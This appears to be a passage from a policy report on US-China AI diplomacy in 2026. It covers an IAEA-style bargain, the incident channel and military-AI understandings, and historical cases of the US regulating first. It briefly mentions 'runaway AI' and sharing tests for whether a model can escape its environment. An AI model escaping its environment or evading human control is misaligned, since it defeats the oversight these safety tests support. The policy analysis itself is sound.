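*The IAEA Solution* proposes a bargain to make restraint attractive to the state that is behind in AI. That state would give up one kind of technology, and the leader would share other technical discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they are not diverting it to weapons.

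Paying the follower not to race would be simpler than sharing discoveries, but the leader might stop paying once the follower had fallen too far behind to respond by racing again. Shared discoveries keep the follower close enough to threaten to race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. The pact can therefore hold without outside enforcement, even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

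When the rewards for being first are high, rivals in the model can avoid a race only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too large nor too small. A plausible explanation is that a follower far behind poses too little threat to keep the leader sharing, while one close behind may prefer to try to win. Whether the current gap of about seven months is within the workable range depends on how much each government thinks it would gain by coming first.

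Shared discoveries would be a better guarantee for China than chip sales, because the United States can stop supplying chips or renting out computing power but cannot take back knowledge it has shared. This also makes sharing discoveries riskier for the United States.

The bargain also depends on separating the technology the follower gives up from the discoveries the leader shares. For AI, that could mean sharing advances in drug discovery while both countries refrained from building superintelligence. But a general method for training better models would help with both drug discovery and superintelligence. The two governments are far from such an exchange, since American agencies accuse Chinese companies of taking capabilities through distillation.

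Safety tests may be easier to share. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sharing a test for whether a model can escape its environment could make Chinese models safer without revealing how to build a better one. The two governments might share the general method of a test but keep the exact questions private, as CAISI does with some of its tests.

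### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The 2026 talks between the US and China had little earlier work to build on. In *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, Bill Bishop, who writes the newsletter Sinocism, notes that the two governments held their first official AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

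Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. Beall writes that Bessent had named two AI risks for the leaders to discuss, weaponization and "runaway AI." The White House's May 17 *Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that they agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability." They discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formally establish one, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

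The dialogue began in September. After meeting China's vice premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent announced on September 20 that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Four days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the countries had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

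Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists three results on AI: a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry listed the same results. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes the summit as producing no major breakthroughs.

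Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that by November 10 the United States and China had discussed safeguards at a technical level but had nothing to announce, IANS reported in *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*. The same day, Bessent said the governments were still setting up the incident channel.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI carry out major military actions on its own.

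VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the military understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. China's account is more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying that Xi urged both countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control."

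In early December 2026, the position was:

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Talks on risks and benefits | Agreed in September |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September, still being set up in November |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Agreed in November according to Bessent, but not in writing |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Agreed in November according to Trump, but undefined |
| Limits on training, compute or automated research | None announced |
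| Inspections of companies or data centers | None announced |
| Chinese access to advanced American chips | Still in dispute |

### What each side says it wants

Xi Jinping said in Washington that China and the United States should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other," according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He wanted the two countries to continue their dialogue, jointly prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control.

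Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed on principles for the relationship as a whole, including fairness, which he said includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage" (Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)). An AI agreement designed to preserve the American lead would violate that principle. The Straits Times reports that China has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up.

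China also wants other countries to have a say. On September 28, a foreign ministry spokesperson called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, with U.S.-China dialogue alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). On October 23, Wang called on China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards," according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). China did not offer to slow its companies down in any of these statements.

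Trump has sent mixed signals. After the Shenzhen meeting, he said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes," but he rejected rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value." At the Asia-Pacific summit there, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation." This position is hard to reconcile with China's preference for the United Nations, though it might allow a narrow agreement between the two countries.

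### First steps or the limit of cooperation

On a hopeful reading, the dialogue could lead to limits on frontier AI. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) calls the dialogue an "off-ramp" from a conflict in which each country is moving to keep the other's models out. He argues that such bans would be costly. One analyst he cites found that Chinese open models accounted for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that offers developers a choice of models.

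The sequence of meetings gives this reading some support. The governments had no formal dialogue in May, but by November they were discussing guardrails and planning to compare safety tests. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that an incident channel requires only an acceptance that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. Officials who learned to classify incidents together could later use the same definitions in an agreement on training or internal use.

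The two countries may instead cooperate on accidents and misuse while competing as hard as ever on capability. Their reported aims before the September summit fit this reading better. According to Tech Trenches, the United States wanted to discuss cyberattacks, distillation, and sharing information about threats, and China's clearest request was for looser export controls. Neither country's reported aims included slowing development.

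Bessent makes the same distinction in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), saying that the military understanding has "nothing to do with competition." Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore expects the competition to change little, because companies in both countries will keep seeking an advantage.

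The second reading is better supported for now. Cooperating on incidents doesn't weaken either country's position in the AI race, so agreeing to it shows little about whether either would accept a limit that did. A definition of "minimum guardrails" that covered training or automated research would be better evidence that they are willing to limit capability, as would a decision by both governments to delay a valuable model.

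Bishop's proposal would limit dialogue between the two countries to risks that neither can fully protect itself against alone, such as engineered diseases and accidental nuclear escalation, and leave their wider competition unresolved. Its list of topics includes frontier-model safety, so even this narrow approach could cover some of the dangers inside AI companies.

### Whether an agreement would last

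An agreement that suits both countries when they sign it may stop suiting one of them later. In the first example, China would accept an American advantage worth 3. If better chips later raised China's chance of winning a race to 60%, racing would be worth −2.6 to China, and it would do better to leave. The countries would need to renegotiate as their strengths changed, or agree in advance on how China's position would improve.

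The talks also depend heavily on relations outside AI. The first dialogue took place under the trade consultation mechanism, so a trade dispute could interrupt the talks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the trade truce lasts only until January 10, 2027. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

A change of leaders could also affect whether states stay in an agreement. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." GZERO Media thinks both Trump and the next American president will find it hard to restrict China's access to chips while keeping relations warm. A promise that rests on two leaders' friendship may not survive a new president, so China has reason to ask for a more durable one.

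The incident channel will be useful only if someone answers it. The Straits Times reports that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Sun recommends naming contacts and agreeing on emergency procedures in advance. These steps would make a false alarm less dangerous, but Harjani notes that the proposed system does not yet involve the companies.

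### Other countries

The United States and China could begin a slowdown on their own, since no other country is close to the frontier. To restrict chips, however, they would need the cooperation of the countries in the chip supply chain. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, the Netherlands builds the most advanced machines for making them, South Korea dominates advanced memory, and Japan supplies equipment and materials. Taiwan's role would be especially awkward because China claims the island as its territory.

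Countries that host data centers would also have to take part, or a developer could rent computing power there. The American rule of November 16 requires licenses for chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The parties to an agreement would need these countries' help to find out who was using the chips and for what.

Many of these countries already belong to groups led by one of the two rivals. The Standard reports that Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the AI supply chain, has 26 signatories, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July, has 37 members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia.

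Some countries deal with both sides. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, and Australia and Singapore kept AI talks with China open after signing an American-led declaration in November. If the United States and China agreed on a limit, each could use its own group to bring in suppliers and hosts. Without an agreement, the groups could make the two countries less dependent on each other, and so less vulnerable to threats that might have led them to agree.

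## What happened when a leading country regulated first

By December 2026, neither the United States nor China had agreed to limit how fast its companies develop AI. The United States could still pass a strict law alone and then ask China to match it. Supporters of acting first think this would help bring about an agreement. Critics think the United States would get nothing from China in return for restraint that it needs to bargain with. Five American measures from 1969 to 1990 offer some evidence, because each time the United States acted before most other countries, which then had to decide whether to follow.

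### A ban that Europe did not copy

In 1974, two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. CFCs cooled refrigerators and propelled the spray from aerosol cans. The United States used almost half of the world's CFCs, and in March 1978 it banned them as propellants in most aerosols.

American consumers had begun to switch away from fluorocarbon aerosols before the 1978 ban. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports that releases from aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) reports that the ban then cut production by nearly 95% at little cost to the public.

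Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, estimated that DuPont and other American manufacturers lost about 20% of the global market because of the American ban on CFCs in aerosols. European governments refused to adopt a similar ban, and their companies went on selling CFCs for aerosols. Benedick (2005), who had negotiated for the United States, told the Senate that European industry wanted to keep its dominant position and delay the cost of switching away from CFCs. By 1982, some members of the American delegation were saying that they would not have banned CFC aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned.

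From 1983, the United States asked other countries to adopt its ban on most aerosols containing CFCs, which would have cost the United States almost nothing more. The talks stalled until British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The next year, DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, came out in favor of international limits.

The 1978 ban had helped change DuPont's interests. As Maxwell and Briscoe explain, it left American manufacturers with more capacity than they could use, which kept their prices and profits low. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs, but customers would not buy them while CFCs were available. DuPont also expected stricter American rules and preferred a treaty that bound its European competitors too. Congress added to the pressure by threatening further cuts at home and trade bans, according to the timeline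 in *CFCs and Other Ozone Depleting Substances*.

In September 1987, the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol. They promised to cut certain CFCs to half their 1986 levels by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). Members also had to restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so those countries would lose suppliers and customers. Sunstein reports that global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals eventually fell by more than 95%.

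Measuring cuts from 1986 levels penalized the United States for having acted early. Other countries could make much of the first cut by giving up CFC aerosols, which Americans had already done. Suppose two countries each use 100 tons of a chemical and one cuts its use to 60. If a treaty then requires both to halve their current use, the early mover ends up at 30 tons and the other at 50. An AI treaty could create the same problem if it required equal percentage cuts in computing power after only one country had regulated. Measuring the cuts from a date before the first national law would avoid this.

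The ozone case was also easier than most. Government analysts expected ozone loss to cause more than five million additional deaths from skin cancer by 2165. Sunstein concludes that the United States would have gained from making the Protocol's cuts even if no other country had. Its position was close to the harmony game described earlier, and it needed a treaty mainly to change what other countries did.

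### Markets that others could not do without

Bank regulators faced a problem much like the AI race. A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners, who bear the first losses if loans go bad. More capital makes a bank safer but makes lending more expensive. Suppose owners expect a return of 15% and the bank's creditors accept 5%. Raising capital from 4% to 8% of the bank's loans adds 40 cents a year to the cost of every $100 it lends.

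In the 1980s, American regulators wanted banks to hold more capital, but Japanese banks held less and captured more than a third of international lending. The political scientist Ethan Kapstein called this the regulator's dilemma, in which a government that makes its own banks safer may drive business to less careful banks abroad.

In January 1987, the United States and the United Kingdom announced a common standard for bank capital. New York and London were the leading financial centers, so foreign banks faced the prospect of having to meet the standard to do business there. The following year, the countries on the Basel Committee, including Japan, agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. The Cato Institute says the accord aimed to make banks sounder and competition less unequal, but doubts that common rules achieved either.

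Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, conclude that the other countries agreed only after the United States had used its power in financial markets to rule out leaving things as they were. They also think that the American proposal came from domestic politics, and that politicians sometimes design international rules to shift costs onto foreigners. On this account, the others accepted the standard because refusing had become more expensive, not because the leader's example had persuaded them.

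Oil tankers are a clearer case of a national law coming first. *A Final Farewell to Single-Hull Oil Tankers* (Helton, 2014) reports that after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* spill off Alaska, Congress required new tankers to have double hulls and gave existing single-hull ships until 2015 at the latest. The law covered foreign ships that entered American waters, so American owners who complied did not lose business on those routes to foreign owners who hadn't.

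In November 1990, the United States proposed a similar rule to the International Maritime Organization, the UN body for shipping. The National Academies trace the later international requirement to that proposal. The international requirement was looser than the American law. According to MarineLink's *Double Hull Update*, it applied to ships ordered from July 1993, three years later than the American law, and accepted a different design with an extra deck through the cargo tanks. Even so, double hulls had become the industry standard by the time of the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998).

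The United States kept its stricter tanker law. MarineLink reported that when other countries amended the international rule in 2001, the United States declared that American law would still apply to every tanker in its waters until it approved the changes. A leading country can therefore prompt an international rule without lowering its own standard to match, at least when it controls who enters its ports.

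### When nobody could check

President Nixon ended the American program to develop biological weapons on November 25, 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States destroyed its stockpiles and converted the facilities, but it gave up relatively little military power because it still had nuclear weapons. Nixon's example appeared to have persuaded the Soviet Union, which at first opposed a British proposal for a treaty but changed its position in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

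However, Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own program at the end of 1971. Britain's draft of the treaty had included on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed them. The Soviet program grew to between 40 and 50 facilities. It had been in breach of the treaty for more than 14 years when the director of one of its main institutes defected to Britain in October 1989. Gorbachev continued to deny that the program existed, and Russia admitted it only in 1992.

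Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, finds several reasons for the program's expansion. Leading biologists wanted money for genetic engineering and knew that the government would pay for weapons sooner than for medicine. They argued that the Americans would use the new techniques for weapons too. Generals tended to copy any new Western technology. The generals also had a good chance of keeping the program secret, which would let them surprise the United States in a war.

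Until 1971, American agencies used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union, falsely, that the American program was continuing. A book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, summarized in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, suggests that this may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the United States had never stopped. But in later testimony, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision.

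It is unclear whether the Soviet Union would have acted differently if the United States had kept its weapons. A secret arsenal may have looked more valuable once the main rival gave up its own, but a continuing American program would also have given Soviet scientists a stronger argument for matching it. The case is better evidence that a country's restraint does not reassure those who cannot confirm it, and that signing a treaty without inspections is a poor guide to what a rival is doing.

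The United States took a much more open approach to the same science. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, issued safety guidelines for recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment in the laboratory and a level of biological containment to limit the chance that an escaped organism would survive.

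The recombinant DNA guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) bound only its own laboratories and the researchers it funded, but the NIH (1976) expected others in the United States and abroad to adopt them. Congress considered extending them to private industry but never did. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reports that most companies chose to comply anyway. Several other countries wrote their own guidelines. Scientists from 15 foreign countries had discussed the dangers with American colleagues at a 1975 conference in California, so many of the people who would have to follow such rules already understood the reasons for them.

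Complying with the NIH guidelines was fairly easy and became easier, because the NIH could amend them more readily than a regulator could amend a law, and many scientists later decided that the first fears had been exaggerated. Meanwhile, Soviet laboratories were secretly using genetic engineering to make diseases more deadly. Voluntary guidelines spread among researchers who wanted to avoid an accident, but they could not restrain a military program that set out to make dangerous organisms.

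### The pattern

| Case | Cost to the United States | Control of a market others needed | Ease of checking | Military value | What others did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological weapons, 1969** | Low | None | Very hard without inspections | High | Signed a treaty, which the Soviet Union secretly broke |
| **CFC aerosols, 1978** | Low for the public, high for manufacturers | Some, through trade measures from 1987 | Fairly easy, with few large producers | Low | Europe refused for years, then joined a treaty |
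| **Bank capital, 1980s** | Business lost to Japanese banks | Strong, with the United Kingdom | Fairly easy, from banks' accounts | None | Agreed to a common standard in 1988 |
| **Double hulls, 1990** | Higher shipping costs, shared with foreign owners | Strong, through American ports | Easy, by looking at the ship | Low | Adopted a later, looser rule |
| **Recombinant DNA, 1976** | Low | None | Hard inside a laboratory | High for weapons work | Many adopted guidelines, while the Soviet Union secretly built weapons |

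Other countries followed most reliably when inspectors could easily see a breach and the activity had little military value. American control of a market seems to have made them follow sooner. The bank standard spread in about a year and a half and the tanker rule in about three years, while nine years passed between the aerosol ban and the Montreal Protocol. It was easier for the United States to act when it had little to lose, but that doesn't explain whether others followed, since it had little to lose on biological weapons too.

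Five cases can't show which of these features mattered most, particularly because the features tend to occur together. The cases are also all American, and each led to a treaty, a common standard or some voluntary imitation, so they leave out national rules that nobody copied.

AI is more like biological weapons than oil tankers, because it has great military value and much of the most worrying work happens inside companies, where a rival cannot see it. It is more encouraging that training a frontier model still takes large data centers, which are harder to hide than a weapons laboratory, and that the United States has some power over access to chips and customers. But a strict law would make the United States give up much more than the leader did in any of the five cases, because it would shrink a lead in AI that the government considers vital. These cases give little reason to expect China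 to follow just because the United States regulated first.

### What acting first would gain or give away

Supporters of an early American law can reply that it would make an agreement easier in other ways, such as by showing that the United States is sincere. A law that cost American companies money would be better evidence of good faith than a speech, although China might dismiss it if Congress tightened export controls at the same time.

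Coleman (2014), writing about climate policy, recommends that a country acting alone choose rules whose costs are visible to everyone, and argues that other countries are more likely to copy simple rules with separable parts. A fixed waiting period before a company uses a new model in its research would meet both conditions better than a long list of safety procedures. China could copy the waiting period without adopting the rest of American AI law.

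Enforcing a domestic law would also train inspectors and show which tests work. American officials could then offer China a method they had already tried on their own companies and explain where it had failed. The two countries could build on the similar compute thresholds they already use. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy describes a proposal by the Strategic Foresight Group to treat models trained with roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations as the most advanced, provided they also show abilities well beyond those of earlier models.

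Regulated companies might also come to support an international agreement, as DuPont did. An American developer that had to wait 90 days between model generations would have good reason to want the same rule for DeepSeek. But DuPont expected to earn more from substitutes than it had from CFCs. A delayed AI company would have nothing similar to sell unless customers would pay more for safer models, and it might find it easier to lobby for repeal.

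The case against regulating first is that it weakens a country's bargaining position. If American companies already wait 90 days, an American offer to wait 90 days is worth nothing to China. The United States could threaten to repeal the law, but the threat would be hard to believe if Congress had passed the law because American safety depended on it.

How much this matters depends on which of the games described earlier the countries are playing. In the prisoner's dilemma, China would benefit from unconditional American restraint and keep racing. In the stag hunt, China would prefer to hold back too, so the same American law would be enough to persuade it. People who think Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI can reasonably favor acting first, while people who think they don't can reasonably expect it to fail.

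Other countries could also respond to a national law with hostility instead of copying it. *AI regulation* describes four ways in which competition between regulators may end: separate local rules, common international rules, one country imposing its rules on the rest, or fragmentation. Disputes in which one country gains at another's expense can push governments toward fragmentation as they retaliate against each other's policies. An American law could have that effect if China saw it as a way to keep Chinese models out of foreign markets.

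### Rules that tighten if the rival reciprocates

A conditional law is meant to keep the benefits of acting first while leaving a country something to bargain with. It sets one requirement that applies immediately and a stricter one that takes effect only if the rival adopts it too. Congress might, for example, require a 30-day wait between model generations now, and 90 days once an independent body certified that China was enforcing a 90-day wait. If China stopped, the American requirement would return to 30 days. Anthropic's safety policy already works somewhat like this, since some of its promises to delay depend on what its competitors do.

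Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma, the lower level is so light that it amounts to racing and the stricter one amounts to holding back. Under this condition, China can no longer get +5 by racing while the United States holds back. It gets 0 if it joins and −4.5 if it refuses, because both countries then race, so joining becomes the better choice. The threat Goldstein and Salib describe, to restrict China's chips, would make refusing even worse for China.

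China might claim to reciprocate and race in secret. Let q be the chance that the United States finds out in time to resume racing on equal terms. Cheating is then worth

−4.5q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 9.5q

to China, which is less than 0 only if q is above about 53%. A conditional law therefore needs fairly good verification, just as a treaty does. The Soviet biological weapons program would have passed as reciprocation for more than 14 years.

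Somebody also has to decide whether the rival has done enough. American companies that were losing business because of the wait would have reason to report Chinese violations, real or imagined, while a president who wanted a trade deal might overlook them. Chinese officials would also doubt the American side, because Congress could repeal the stricter level or a president could block it. An independent certifying body would help only if both governments trusted its judgment.

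Two conditional laws can also leave both countries waiting indefinitely if each promises to tighten its rules only after the other has. The laws could instead take effect together on a set date if both governments had passed matching versions by then. That would require a lot of negotiation in advance, and the result would resemble an unsigned treaty.

The most serious weakness is that if China refused, the United States would be left with the 30-day wait even if its own experts thought 90 days were necessary to study a model safely. A government can reduce this problem by making only the measures that use up its lead, such as long waits and limits on computing power, conditional on China's agreement. The United States could require security against theft, incident reports and outside testing whatever China did, because these would protect Americans from failures at American companies and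 use up little or none of the lead.
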